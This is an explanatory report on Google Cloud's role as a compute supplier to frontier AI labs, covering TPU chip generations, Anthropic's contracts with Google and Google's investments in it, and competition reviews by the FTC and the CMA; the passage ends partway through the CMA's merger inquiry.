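# Google Cloud as a compute supplier to frontier AI labs

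## What does Google Cloud supply to AI labs, and who buys it?

Google Cloud, part of Google's parent company Alphabet, is a cloud provider: it rents out computing power, storage and software from data centres. Its customers include frontier labs, the companies that develop AI models at or near the current limit of capability. The labs mainly want compute, the computing power used to train and run those models. Google also develops its own frontier models, called Gemini, so it sells to companies that compete with it. Its largest known customer among the labs is Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Google is also an investor in Anthropic.

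A few AI labs buy chips and build their own data centres, but most rent at least part of the computing capacity they use, because a data centre takes years to build and requires heavy spending long before it earns any money. Rijo (2026), in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*, found in Alphabet's quarterly filing $924.4 billion of purchase commitments, including for chips, servers and electricity, plus $130.5 billion of data-centre and energy leases that had not yet started. Few labs could raise money on that scale. Renting lets them pay as the machines come into use, though a long contract can oblige a lab to pay for capacity it turns out not to need.

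### How a TPU differs from a GPU

A neural network spends most of its running time multiplying matrices, which are large tables of numbers. A GPU (graphics processing unit) does this on thousands of small programmable cores, alongside circuits for matrix arithmetic that Nvidia, the main manufacturer, has added over the years. The same chip can also render images or simulate the weather. Google's TPU (tensor processing unit) can do far fewer kinds of work. Its central component is a matrix unit, a grid of multipliers that pass numbers to their neighbours, so the chip can fetch a number from memory once and use it many times. A vector unit handles the steps between matrix multiplications.

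Speed also depends on memory. Each chip has a small, very fast memory on the chip itself and a much larger high-bandwidth memory beside it. When data arrives from the larger memory too slowly, the multipliers sit idle.

Google's current generally available TPU is Ironwood, the seventh generation. In April 2026 Google announced two eighth-generation chips: TPU 8t, mainly for training, and TPU 8i, mainly for running finished models (inference). The figures below come from Google Cloud's *TPU7x (Ironwood)* and from *Inside the eighth-generation TPU*, by Google Cloud employees Gupta and Mugazambi (2026). A petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations a second, and the number of bits is the precision of each calculation.

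| | Ironwood | TPU 8t | TPU 8i |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main use | Training and inference | Large-scale training | Inference and reasoning |
| Peak compute per chip | 4.6 petaflops (8-bit) | 12.6 petaflops (4-bit) | 10.1 petaflops (4-bit) |
| High-bandwidth memory | 192 GiB | 216 GB | 288 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 7,380 GB/s | 6,528 GB/s | 8,601 GB/s |
| Chips in one linked group | 9,216 | 9,600 | 1,152 (up to 1,024 active) |

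The compute row needs care because the new chip's figure is for 4-bit arithmetic and the old chip's is for 8-bit. Vahdat writes in *Our eighth generation TPUs* that a full group of 8t chips delivers 121 exaflops (an exaflop is a thousand petaflops), "nearly 3x" the previous generation. That ratio is correct for the published figures, since Ironwood's multiply out to about 42.5 exaflops. But according to Gupta and Mugazambi, the 4-bit mode doubles the matrix unit's throughput, so a lab that trains at 8 bits should expect a gain closer to 1.4-fold per group.

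The newest GPUs have roughly three times the peak speed of Google's TPU 8t. Tom's Hardware lists 12.6 petaflops for the 8t, compared with 35 for Nvidia's Vera Rubin R200 in training and 40 for AMD's MI455X. These figures don't show which chip is cheaper to use, because that depends on how much useful work a lab gets per dollar. Google claims up to 2.7 times more training performance per dollar for the 8t and up to 80% more inference performance per dollar for the 8i, but both comparisons are with its own Ironwood chip, not an Nvidia chip.

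Google's case for the TPU rests more on the links between chips. A frontier model is far too large for one chip, so engineers split it across thousands, which have to exchange results at every step of training. Each Ironwood chip links directly to six neighbours in a torus, here a three-dimensional grid whose opposite edges are connected. All 9,216 chips in a full group, which Google calls a pod, can reach one another over these links without using the data centre's slower general network. In Nvidia's NVL72 systems, switches instead join 72 GPUs so that each has a short path to every other, and a separate network connects the systems.

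The torus suits training, where most traffic passes between neighbouring chips, better than it suits inference. Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which send each fragment of text to a few specialised sub-networks that may sit on any of the connected chips. In a torus of 8 by 8 by 16 chips, the farthest chip is halfway around the ring in each dimension, so a message may need 4 + 4 + 8 = 16 hops. For the 8i, Google replaced the torus with a layout named Boardfly, which has a longest route of seven hops. Each board holds four chips, each group has eight boards with a direct link between every pair of boards, and optical connections join 36 groups.

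In November Google added two variants. TPU 8i Max has double the compute and memory of the 8i, for models that must process very long documents, and TPU 8tx has a sealed hardware area that protects data and model weights (the numbers a model has learned) while the chip is running (Dotson, 2026, *Google advances agentic AI custom silicon expanding TPU family*). None of the four eighth-generation systems was on general sale at the time. *Google adds two new specialized chips for AI agents and security*, from Tom's Hardware, listed them all as "coming soon" on 12 November 2026, and later that month Google Cloud's documentation still gave Ironwood as the latest TPU available. In April Vahdat had promised general availability of the 8t and 8i before the end of the year.

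### Moving a model from one chip to the other

Developers mostly write models in a framework such as PyTorch or JAX, which hides the details of the chip. For TPUs, a compiler named XLA then translates that code into instructions for the hardware. Switching to TPUs is harder when labs have also written kernels, short programs that maximize the speed of one operation on one type of chip. A kernel in CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, will not run on a TPU. Engineers have to rewrite it, usually in Google's equivalent, Pallas, and split the work into blocks that fit the TPU's on-chip memory. They also have to divide the model differently to suit the torus. Ironwood adds a complication because each chip has two halves with separate memory and appears to the software as two devices. The lab then has to check that the model gives the same results at an acceptable speed.

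Google plays down the work of moving models to its chips. Gupta and Mugazambi write that customers can bring existing PyTorch models over "just as they are", through a feature that was still in preview in April 2026. In its documentation, Google Cloud makes a narrower promise, that "supported" models, which engineers have already tuned and tested for Ironwood, will run without code changes. Many of these are popular open models. A lab with an unpublished design has to do its own tuning. The semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis expects the software for outside users "to mature rapidly", which implies that it is not yet mature. Once a lab has made the move, later ones take less work. Google says code that runs on Ironwood also runs on the eighth generation.

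### Three routes to a TPU

The oldest way for labs to use Google's chips is to rent them in Google's own data centres. The customer reserves anything from four chips to a whole pod and accesses them through Google's cloud software. Google owns the machines, runs the building and replaces broken hardware, while the lab controls the software it runs on the machines. Large customers can reserve chips in what Google calls All Capacity mode, in which Google holds none back and gives the customer a full view of the hardware's layout, use and health.

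More recently, Google has begun selling complete TPU systems that customers install in their own data centres. Thomas Kurian, Google Cloud's chief executive, told investors in October that such a system includes the hardware, system software, compilers and optical networking (Haranas, 2026, *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’*). The customer controls the site and its power supply, and would ordinarily run the machines too. Kurian's description does not cover how much of the maintenance Google does.

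Google also supplies TPUs through other companies. Oracle plans to offer them on its own cloud in 2027, becoming the first competing cloud provider to do so, according to Hale (2026), in *'The next generation of AI will require a diverse range of compute'*. A lab that used the service would be Oracle's customer, and Oracle would presumably run the machines. Google has a separate agreement with Crux AI, an infrastructure company that will offer TPU systems to its own clients. Rijo found in Alphabet's filing that Crux is a joint venture in which Google holds a minority stake, and that its contract with Google is worth $16.8 billion. It is less clear who will run Crux's machines day to day than who will run Oracle's.

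When Google rents out a machine, it can measure how heavily the customer uses it and can switch it off. It is much less able to do either with a system it has sold.

### The size of the business

Google Cloud's revenue rose 103% from a year earlier to $30.71 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and its operating income rose from $3.59 billion to $11.12 billion, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Year-over-year revenue growth was 82% in the previous quarter, according to Pichai's *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026). These figures cover everything Google Cloud sells, including databases, security products and access to Gemini, not just compute for AI labs.

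Google Cloud's backlog, or contracted revenue for services not yet delivered, stood at $561 billion. Alphabet expects to book slightly more than 55% of it within 24 months, according to 网易's *谷歌母公司Alphabet(GOOGL.US)Q3电话会* (2026), a Chinese account of the earnings call. That is about $310 billion, or $155 billion a year. Third-quarter revenue multiplied by four is about $123 billion, so existing contracts would raise annual revenue well above its current level if customers pay and Google can deliver. The $567.7 billion that Rijo reports is the backlog for all of Alphabet.

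It is harder to tell how much of this comes from selling TPU systems. Kurian called the sales "a meaningful contributor" to revenue growth, but he attributed the "vast majority" of revenue to Google Cloud Platform, the main rental and software business, and said growth was very strong even without the systems. Management expects system sales to rise markedly in 2027. For these systems, Google has to buy components and build up stock before it can deliver and invoice customers, which was one reason Alphabet's free cash flow for the quarter was minus $9.1 billion. Kurian told investors that signed contracts covered all of the TPU stock.

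### Which labs buy

Google does not publish a full customer list. Kurian said in October that Google had more than 100 "significant" TPU customers. Twelve days later, Vahdat (2026), in *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max*, cited "nearly 100", including frontier labs, trading firms, retailers and universities. Google's announcements confirm some customers by name, such as the trading firm Citadel Securities.

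For labs other than Anthropic, the evidence here comes from press and analyst reports. It is strongest for Meta, which Tom's Hardware lists among Google's TPU customers, describing its move to the chips as recent. SemiAnalysis also names Meta, along with Elon Musk's xAI and Safe Superintelligence, the start-up co-founded by former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. Such mentions show that a relationship exists, but not how large it is or how long it will last. A lab can also be a Google Cloud customer without using TPUs, because Google rents out Nvidia GPUs too.

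SemiAnalysis described OpenAI as only a potential TPU customer, but estimated that it had already saved about 30% on its fleet of Nvidia chips because the threat of switching won it better terms. If that is right, Google's chips affect what labs pay even when those labs buy nothing from Google. The estimate is SemiAnalysis's own, and neither OpenAI nor Nvidia has an obvious reason to confirm it.

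### Supplier and competitor

Google designs TPUs with its own models in mind. Vahdat writes that Google designed the 8t and 8i with Google DeepMind, its AI research arm, and calls the generation "Co-designed for Gemini, open for everyone". Outside labs therefore use hardware that a rival helped design. This probably does them little harm as long as their models resemble Gemini in structure, and Google has a commercial reason to keep the chips useful to others. A lab trying a very different design would run a greater risk that the chips suit it poorly.

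The sharper conflict is over capacity, which is in short supply. Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, told investors in October that Google was working to bring more online to meet demand from cloud customers. In the same remarks, which NetEase carries in translation, he said that use of Gemini 4 Argon, released two weeks earlier, had grown 3.5 times as fast in its first week on Google's developer platform as use of Gemini 3 had, even under compute constraints. So the shortage affects Google's own products as well as its customers. Google also plans to use more computing power from other companies in the fourth quarter, which would reduce its cloud profit margin somewhat.

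These statements describe a shortage but don't explain how Google allocates the capacity it has. Contracts partly determine that. Google can't use capacity that a lab has reserved for Gemini without breaking an agreement, and its $561 billion backlog means it has already promised a great deal of future capacity. It has the most discretion over new chips, unreserved machines, and the order in which it serves customers who want more. A lab that needs extra compute at short notice is therefore asking a competitor that could use the same chips itself.

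Selling whole systems only partly eases the problem. Vahdat calls power, "not just chip supply", a binding constraint in today's data centres, and a system in a customer's building uses the customer's electricity. When power is short, Google can therefore supply such a buyer and keep its own sites free for Gemini and for tenants, but a chip shortage would still leave Google's own researchers without the systems it sells.

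## How do Google's contracts with Anthropic and its investment in it work?

Until October 2026, outsiders knew about Google's contracts with Anthropic and its investment in the company mainly from press reports and short announcements. To sell shares to the public, Anthropic then had to file a prospectus describing its largest contracts. It filed the first version on 26 October, an amended one on 2 November and a final one around the start of trading on 19 November. Some figures changed between versions, and several differ from press reports earlier in the year.

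### From a million chips to several gigawatts

Anthropic became a Google Cloud customer in early 2023, and Google began investing in it the same year. By 2025 Google had invested more than $3 billion and owned 14% of the company. DatacenterDynamics, citing court documents seen by The New York Times, reported that Google could own at most 15% and had no voting rights, board seats or board observer rights.

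Google and Anthropic's first very large chip deal came in October 2025. According to *Expanding our use of Google Cloud TPUs and Services* (2025), Anthropic planned to use up to one million TPUs, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars, and expected well over a gigawatt of capacity to come online in 2026.

Two more deals followed in April 2026. On 6 April, Anthropic (2026) announced an agreement with Google and Broadcom, a chip company that helps Google design its TPUs, for "multiple gigawatts" of capacity starting in 2027. Broadcom later put the amount at 3.5 gigawatts in a securities filing. News came on 24 April of a large Google investment in Anthropic, together with 5 gigawatts of capacity from Google Cloud over five years. TechCrunch's *Google to invest up to $40B in Anthropic in cash and compute* described the 5 gigawatts as "fresh", which would bring the total to 8.5 gigawatts. But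 it also described the second deal as an expansion of the first, so the two figures may overlap.

Amazon kept its place throughout. In both years Anthropic called Amazon its primary cloud provider and training partner.

### What Anthropic must pay Google

Google and Anthropic set the payment terms in a hosting agreement that they signed in March 2026 and were still amending in October. Anthropic must spend at least $121.3 billion with Google between April 2026 and July 2033, whether or not it uses the capacity, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). The figure was $114.5 billion in the version filed a week earlier, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026).

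The $121.3 billion is a minimum commitment with a true-up, meaning that if Anthropic spends less, it must pay Google the difference. If it had spent only $100 billion by July 2033, for example, it would owe another $21.3 billion and get no compute for that payment. Zinner's *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (2026) reports "certain adjustments and exceptions", which may include late delivery by Google. Anthropic can end the contract early only if Google commits a material (serious) breach and fails to remedy it.

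The minimum averages about $16.5 billion a year over seven years and four months. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17.0 billion, slightly more than that annual average. Actual payments will probably be less even, rising as Google delivers more capacity.

Price is one reason to accept such terms. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term compute in the third quarter and told investors that this "currently costs significantly more than comparable compute" under its multi-year contracts. That spending and $2.0 billion of charges for a donation programme were the main reasons for the quarter's operating loss of $567 million.

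Anthropic has also agreed to buy more TPU capacity from Google and other providers for delivery between 2028 and 2031, at an estimated cost of $125 billion to $150 billion. The final cost depends on pricing, how much capacity the providers deliver and certain deployment conditions. Anthropic leaves the estimate out of its table of contractual commitments. Adding it to the $121.3 billion would mix a forecast with a firm minimum and count other companies' sales as Google's.

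Earlier reports gave a larger figure than the filing. In May, Reuters' *Anthropic commits to $200B Google cloud deal with chip capacity* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that Anthropic would spend $200 billion with Google over five years, more than 40% of Google's backlog at the time. The Decoder's *Anthropic commits $200 billion to Google Cloud over five years* connected this to the 5-gigawatt agreement and gave a start date of 2027. Zinner could not establish whether the $200 billion and the filing's minimum cover the same agreements. The $200 billion may include some of the TPU capacity planned for 2028 to 2031, since the periods overlap. The filing is the better source for what Anthropic firmly owes. Its minimum equals about 22% of Google Cloud's $561 billion backlog at the end of September, and Anthropic had already paid part of that minimum by then.

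### Commitments to other suppliers

Anthropic has made similar promises to Amazon and Microsoft, and looser ones to SpaceXAI, the AI business of Elon Musk's SpaceX. The table uses Sean's figures from the 2 November filing for the three cloud companies, and Zinner's account of the SpaceXAI terms from the October version.

| Supplier | Commitment | Period | Average per year | How Anthropic can leave |
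|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3bn | April 2026 to July 2033 | $16.5bn | Unremedied material breach by Google |
| Amazon | At least $110.0bn | May 2026 to April 2036 | $11.0bn | Unremedied material breach by Amazon |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9bn | November 2026 to June 2033 | $6.7bn | Breach by Microsoft; can also cancel undelivered capacity |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5bn | Into 2029 | About $37bn at the full rate | 90 days' notice, from early 2027 |

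The SpaceXAI contracts are the most expensive per month and the easiest to end. In May, Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) covered the first, which was to cost $1.25 billion a month. Later additions raise the bill to about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceXAI has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expected to happen in December 2026. Anthropic would pay the full $120.5 billion only if neither side cancelled. It can avoid paying for compute it doesn't want, but it is less certain of keeping compute it needs, because SpaceXAI has the same right to cancel and develops a competing model, Grok.

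Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases totaled $895.4 billion on 2 November, so the Google minimum is about 14% of the total. About $213.8 billion of that total carries cancellation rights or depends on prerequisites, according to a summary in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option and TPU Use* (2026).

### What Google has paid Anthropic

Google bought Anthropic shares twice in 2026, for about $10 billion each time. The first purchase was of non-voting preferred shares at a $350 billion valuation, under an agreement signed in March and announced in April. The agreement also lets Anthropic request further funding until December 2030. Access to this funding depends on Anthropic's revenue over the previous twelve months and on conditions under certain compute agreements with third parties. Google can defer the part tied to revenue targets, which Anthropic says it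 has historically exceeded.

Accounts of this conditional finance differ by $10 billion. Bloomberg's *Google Plans to Invest Up to $40 Billion in Anthropic* (2026) put it at $30 billion in April. Rijo (2026) gave the same figure in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, after going through the financing contracts attached to the filing. Zinner, working from the October prospectus, found up to $20 billion, none of which Anthropic had drawn by 30 June. The prospectus figure is the right one for the amount Anthropic could still request before the share offering. It is unclear what happened to the other $10 billion.

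The March agreement also gave Google an option, which it used, to buy up to $10 billion of shares alongside the public offering at the public price. Anthropic's closing announcement of 20 November (Anthropic, 2026) listed Google among seven companies that together bought $26.0 billion of shares at $83 each. The announcement does not break down the total by buyer, but Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, found in the final prospectus that Google paid about $10 billion. At $83 each, that is roughly 120 million shares. The purchase reduced Google's conditional finance by the same amount, from $20 billion to $10 billion. Anthropic therefore received the cash immediately and without conditions, but Google's total commitment did not grow.

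After these sales, Google owned 13.4% of Anthropic and Amazon 14.6%. These percentages exclude extra shares that Anthropic sold through the banks running the offering, which dilute both stakes slightly. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026) reports 13.7% for Google, based on a filing made before the final price was set, when Anthropic planned a smaller offering at $70 to $78 a share.

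Google's contract caps its ownership at 14.99%, but Google can waive the cap, so its actual stake may be higher. Amazon now holds well over its own 12% cap, so either Amazon has waived it or the contract measures ownership differently from the prospectus. If the November purchase had taken Google over its limit, Google would have received fewer shares and provided the rest of the money through a note, a form of debt.

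Including earlier rounds, Google has invested more than $23 billion in Anthropic. Amazon had invested $18 billion by October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026), and did not take part in the November sale. Amazon probably owns more of Anthropic than Google does, for less money, because it bought earlier, when the company was worth far less. Fortune (2026) put Amazon's early instalments, which started in 2023, at around $8 billion.

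The Class N shares Google bought in November have the same claim on profits as ordinary Class A shares but carry no vote except where the law requires one. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), they generally convert into Class A shares when the holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer. Google can therefore sell its stake at the value of voting stock, though it cannot acquire the votes itself.

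### Broadcom's notes and Google's guarantees

Suppliers also finance Anthropic in ways other than buying its shares. Broadcom leases chip equipment to an Anthropic subsidiary for a quarterly fee, and it has agreed to accept notes in place of up to $42 billion of those fees. The notes let Anthropic postpone payment but don't provide it with cash. Rijo found that they carry 9% interest a year, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during a contractual "Breach Period". Broadcom adds the interest to the debt each quarter instead of collecting it, so at 9%, $1 billion of fees postponed for five years would become a debt of about $1.56 billion. In November Broadcom also bought about $1 billion of Anthropic's shares.

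Google's lease guarantees help developers finance data centres. A developer usually borrows to build one, and its banks want to know that a tenant will pay the rent for many years. A young company with enormous commitments is a risky tenant, so Google promises to pay the rent if the tenant stops. In July 2026, MediaPost's *Google To Guarantee Billions For Anthropic's Lease Of Data Centers* (2026) reported that banks led by Morgan Stanley would lend $15 billion to Nexus Data Centers, a Texas developer, with Google guaranteeing Anthropic's rent.

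These promises grew from $6.5 billion at the end of September 2025 to up to $44 billion by July 2026, according to Dina (2026), in *Google now guarantees $44bn of other people's rent*. Sean (2026), in *Alphabet's data center backstops nearly triple to $48B*, found in Alphabet's quarterly filing that they had reached $48.0 billion by 30 September and that the company had promised another $27.7 billion. The totals cover every tenant that Google backs, so they are an upper limit on its exposure to Anthropic's rent. In return, Google takes over the data-centre space if a tenant defaults. Dina argues that the guarantees are also a way of selling TPUs in competition with Nvidia's chips.

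### Who loses if demand falls short

If Claude's sales were much lower than Anthropic expects, Anthropic's shareholders would take the first losses, because the company would still owe its minimum payments. Anthropic held $131.9 billion of cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and expected to keep about $117 billion from the November share sales. Together, these sums would cover its $70.7 billion of commitments for the twelve months after September more than three times over. It could also drop SpaceXAI's capacity during 2027.

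The later years are less certain. That $70.7 billion is already slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate. Before the offering, EconoTimes reported doubts from Mitchell Green of the investment firm Lead Edge Capital, who said Anthropic must grow substantially to meet its computing commitments. The figures support his view, but such growth is plausible, since revenue rose 47% in the third quarter alone.

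Google would face serious losses if Anthropic ran out of money. Anthropic might be unable to make the true-up payments it owed, so part of Google Cloud's backlog might never become revenue. Google's 13.4% stake in Anthropic would also lose value, and Google would have to start paying rent on the data centres it had guaranteed. It would still own the TPUs in its own data centres, and while compute remains scarce, it could use them and the guaranteed buildings for Gemini or other customers. That would help if Anthropic had lost business to a rival, but much less if demand for AI had fallen generally.

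Broadcom would be left with unpaid notes and less valuable shares. Some outside lenders would also be at risk. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* describes a debt deal of about $36 billion to fund a separate company that buys TPUs and leases them to Anthropic. The investment firms Apollo and Blackstone have been placing the debt with lenders, who rely largely on Anthropic's lease payments. The banks lending to Nexus are safer because Google has promised to pay the rent if Anthropic does not.

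### Does the financing bind Anthropic?

Critics call arrangements like these circular because a supplier gives money to a customer, who spends it with the supplier. The supplier's sales go up, although nobody outside the circle has bought anything. Axios' *Google's $40B Anthropic move is Big Tech's latest huge AI bet* (2026) mentioned the issue when Google announced its April investment.

For the share purchases, the criticism fits 2025 better than late 2026. In the first half of 2025, Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost about twice its revenue, so investors had to pay for much of it. By the third quarter of 2026, these costs had fallen to about 58 cents for each dollar of revenue. The roughly $20 billion that Google paid for shares in 2026 would cover a little over 14 months of the average minimum payment to Google, and Anthropic has to pay for the other six years with other money.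 Suppliers did not provide most of the money in November either. Anthropic received $91.6 billion from the public offering, before fees, and $26.0 billion from the seven companies.

The criticism applies more strongly to the notes and guarantees. Anthropic can spend the money from Google's equity investment on anything, including Nvidia GPUs, but it can use Broadcom's notes only to pay rent on Broadcom's equipment. Google's guarantees, if Dina is right about their purpose, help to sell TPUs. Both the notes and the guarantees probably let Anthropic take on more TPU capacity than it could finance alone, which would increase demand for the chips. Amazon's remaining offer of finance, worth up to $15 billion, has a similar effect. It becomes available in steps of $5 billion as Anthropic reaches capacity milestones under its contracts with Amazon.

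Anthropic's minimum spending commitments limit the independence it might gain from having several suppliers. It trains and runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs, and says this lets it match each job to the most suitable chip. But each minimum applies separately, so if Anthropic moved work from Google to Amazon and fell below Google's minimum, it would still have to pay Google the difference. The minimums for Google, Amazon and Microsoft together average about $34 billion a year, while Anthropic's total compute and infrastructure costs were running at about $39 billion a year in the third quarter. At that level of spending, it would have little room to move work away from any of the three. That room increases as Anthropic grows, because it can spend anything above the minimums with any supplier.

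Google's shares give it almost no formal say in how Anthropic is run. The founders hold 50.1% of the general shareholder vote through a single special share, and that vote elects three of the seven directors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, elects the other four. Google's leverage comes from its contracts, for example its right to defer finance linked to revenue targets. Zinner notes that having such rights does not show that a supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic.

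Anthropic also depends on the cloud companies to reach customers. About 44% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came through their marketplaces, where businesses can buy access to Claude, down from 48% a year earlier. PitchBook (2026) warned before the filing that Amazon and Google are Anthropic's largest investors as well as its largest commercial partners, so if either pulled back, Anthropic would lose revenue and financial support together. Google's lack of votes does not reduce that risk. The 44% covers several cloud companies, so Google's share of the risk is less certain.

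## Does Google's position restrict competition, and what have regulators found?

Google sells compute to AI labs that it competes with, and it owns part of one of them, Anthropic. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) studied Google's partnership with Anthropic but did not assess whether it was legal. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) considered whether the partnership counts as a merger and decided that it had no power to review it. Neither ruled on whether the partnership harms competition. The CMA also investigated the cloud market as a whole, and the US Justice Department tried for a time to make Google sell its Anthropic shares. None of these inquiries found that Google's dealings with AI labs broke the law.

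### Google's share of chips and of the cloud market

Google probably owns more AI compute than any other company. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates in *Who owns the world's compute?* that Google holds around 25% of all the compute sold since 2022, with about three quarters of that holding in TPUs. Ownership is also becoming more concentrated. The group estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

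Google is the third-largest cloud provider. TechInsights' *GenAI Helps Drive Quarterly Cloud Revenues to $119 Billion* puts Amazon at 28% of worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure in the fourth quarter of 2025, Microsoft at 21% and Google at 14%. In the year to the second quarter of 2026, Google gained two percentage points and Amazon lost two, according to CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026*. Google's share is smaller in Europe. The CMA's *Cloud services market investigation* (2025) put its 2024 share in the UK and the European Economic Area at 5–10%, against 30–40% each for Microsoft and Amazon in basic infrastructure such as processing and storage.

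The two kinds of share differ because Epoch AI counts AI chips, including those Google keeps for Gemini and its other products, while cloud market figures measure customer spending, much of which goes on storage, databases and ordinary processors. Neither measures Google's share of the market for very large blocks of AI chips, where frontier labs buy. The CMA found that services built on such chips are not a substitute for ordinary cloud infrastructure, and that they have few customers, mainly AI model developers.

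Owning chips also isn't the same as deciding what they do. Google divides its chips between Google DeepMind, other internal uses and cloud customers, as Epoch AI notes, and a customer decides what to run on the capacity it has reserved. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little hardware but use a great deal. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five developers were using in December 2025, in units equal to one Nvidia H100 GPU:

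| Developer | Median estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

On the median figures, Anthropic had about three quarters as much compute as Google's own lab, so if Google was trying to keep compute from Anthropic, it wasn't succeeding. But Amazon was Anthropic's main supplier, so the figures may reflect Anthropic's access to other suppliers more than Google's willingness to supply a rival.

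Labs may have fewer alternatives in future. Epoch AI thinks most AI compute probably does not go to frontier labs now, so the labs have room to outbid other users. It expects the top labs may take a much larger share within a few years. Their growth would then depend more directly on how many chips manufacturers can produce.

### The FTC's study of cloud and AI partnerships

In January 2024 the FTC ordered Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI to hand over contracts and internal documents. It used section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it study an industry without accusing anyone. FTC staff published the results a year later in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), based on documents supplied up to September 2024. They stated that they had not assessed whether anyone had acted illegally, and that analyzing the effect on competition was beyond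 the report's scope.

Staff found that the cloud companies had received shares and, depending on the partnership, rights to part of the developer's revenue, to be consulted on important decisions, or to equal or preferential treatment. In at least one case the developer effectively could not release a new model itself before putting it on its partner's cloud. The developers received engineering help and discounted compute, and in return promised to spend much of the investment on their partner's cloud services. Press reports cited by staff put Google's investment in Anthropic at $2.55 billion and Anthropic's spending commitment to Google at $3 billion or more. One cloud provider wrote internally that its downside was limited because it could resell the infrastructure or use it itself if its partner ran out of money.

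To protect confidential information, staff usually wrote "at least one partnership" instead of naming the companies, so most of the more striking terms can't be attributed to Google. Some may come from the partnership between Microsoft and OpenAI, which was much more exclusive.

### Access, switching costs and sensitive information

Staff identified three areas to watch. One was access to inputs, mainly compute and skilled engineers. A cloud provider that profits when its partner succeeds might limit the compute it offers to the partner's competitors. In 2023 one provider wrote that it could not serve a growing number of start-ups that needed short bursts of GPU capacity and could not commit to long contracts. Large commitments could also hurt smaller cloud companies by tying up the customers they need to grow. On talent, staff pointed to Google's 2024 deal with the chatbot company Character.AI,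 whose chief executive moved to Google and became one of three leaders of its Gemini work.

Google's defence on access is that it sells widely. It would also lose revenue by refusing to supply other labs, so a complete refusal is unlikely. But when chips are scarce, a supplier can still disadvantage small start-ups by serving its largest customers first, even without intending to exclude anyone.

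Staff also worried about switching costs. OpenAI agreed in July 2019 to move its services to Microsoft's cloud, and changes to its public code suggest that the move was still under way 17 months later. Staff noted that Google and Amazon offered their own chips only through their own clouds, so a lab leaving either cloud had to change chips too. That is no longer entirely true of Google, whose TPUs are becoming available outside its cloud. A lab can leave Google's data centres and keep its TPU software, but it would still depend on Google for the chips.

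When the FTC opened its inquiry, Google said its cloud was open, unlike those of companies that lock their customers in. Its contracts with Anthropic partly support this claim, since Anthropic is free to use other chips and has already done the engineering work to use them. Anthropic's minimum spending commitment is a bigger obstacle to leaving than the software is.

The remaining concern was sensitive information. Staff found that cloud companies could learn about their partners' finances, future infrastructure needs and methods of developing models. At least one company had access to its partner's model outputs and planned to train its own models on them. Cloud companies can also see which models customers use on their AI marketplaces, such as Google's Vertex AI, which gives them information about labs they have never invested in.

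There is little public evidence on whether Google steers Anthropic's business or what it learns from working with the company. The CMA reviewed both companies' internal documents in 2024 and found that most of their contact was technical and concerned the compute and distribution agreements. This is evidence against Google steering Anthropic's business. But engineers working together to run a model on TPUs are likely to exchange the kind of knowledge that concerned the FTC's staff.

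The commissioners disagreed about publishing these concerns. In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025), Ferguson, joined by Commissioner Melissa Holyoak, supported releasing the factual findings but objected to the part on areas to watch. Ferguson argued that a quick study of three partnerships could not support broad conclusions, and that readers should skip that part or read it with "tremendous skepticism". But Ferguson also wrote that the FTC must prevent large technology companies from controlling AI innovators to blunt a competitive threat. Days later Ferguson became the FTC's chairman, which made the agency less likely to build a case on the staff's concerns.

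### Why the CMA did not investigate the Anthropic partnership

The CMA can review a deal only if it creates a "relevant merger situation". For a completed deal, the CMA's *Alphabet Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) sets out three conditions:

- The two businesses have ceased to be distinct, because one has gained at least material influence over the other. This is the lowest level of control that UK merger law recognises.
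- The target's UK turnover is above £70 million, or the deal meets a test based on the companies' share of supply in the UK.
- No more than four months have passed since the deal took place or its important facts became known, whichever is later.

The CMA's mergers team had picked out the partnership because it saw a reasonable chance that these conditions were met and that competition would suffer. While examining Amazon's investment, it had learned of a side letter that gave Google the right to consult and advise Anthropic's managers on significant business issues. The formal inquiry opened on 24 October 2024 and ended on 19 November, according to the CMA's *Alphabet Inc. (Google LLC) / Anthropic merger inquiry* (2024).

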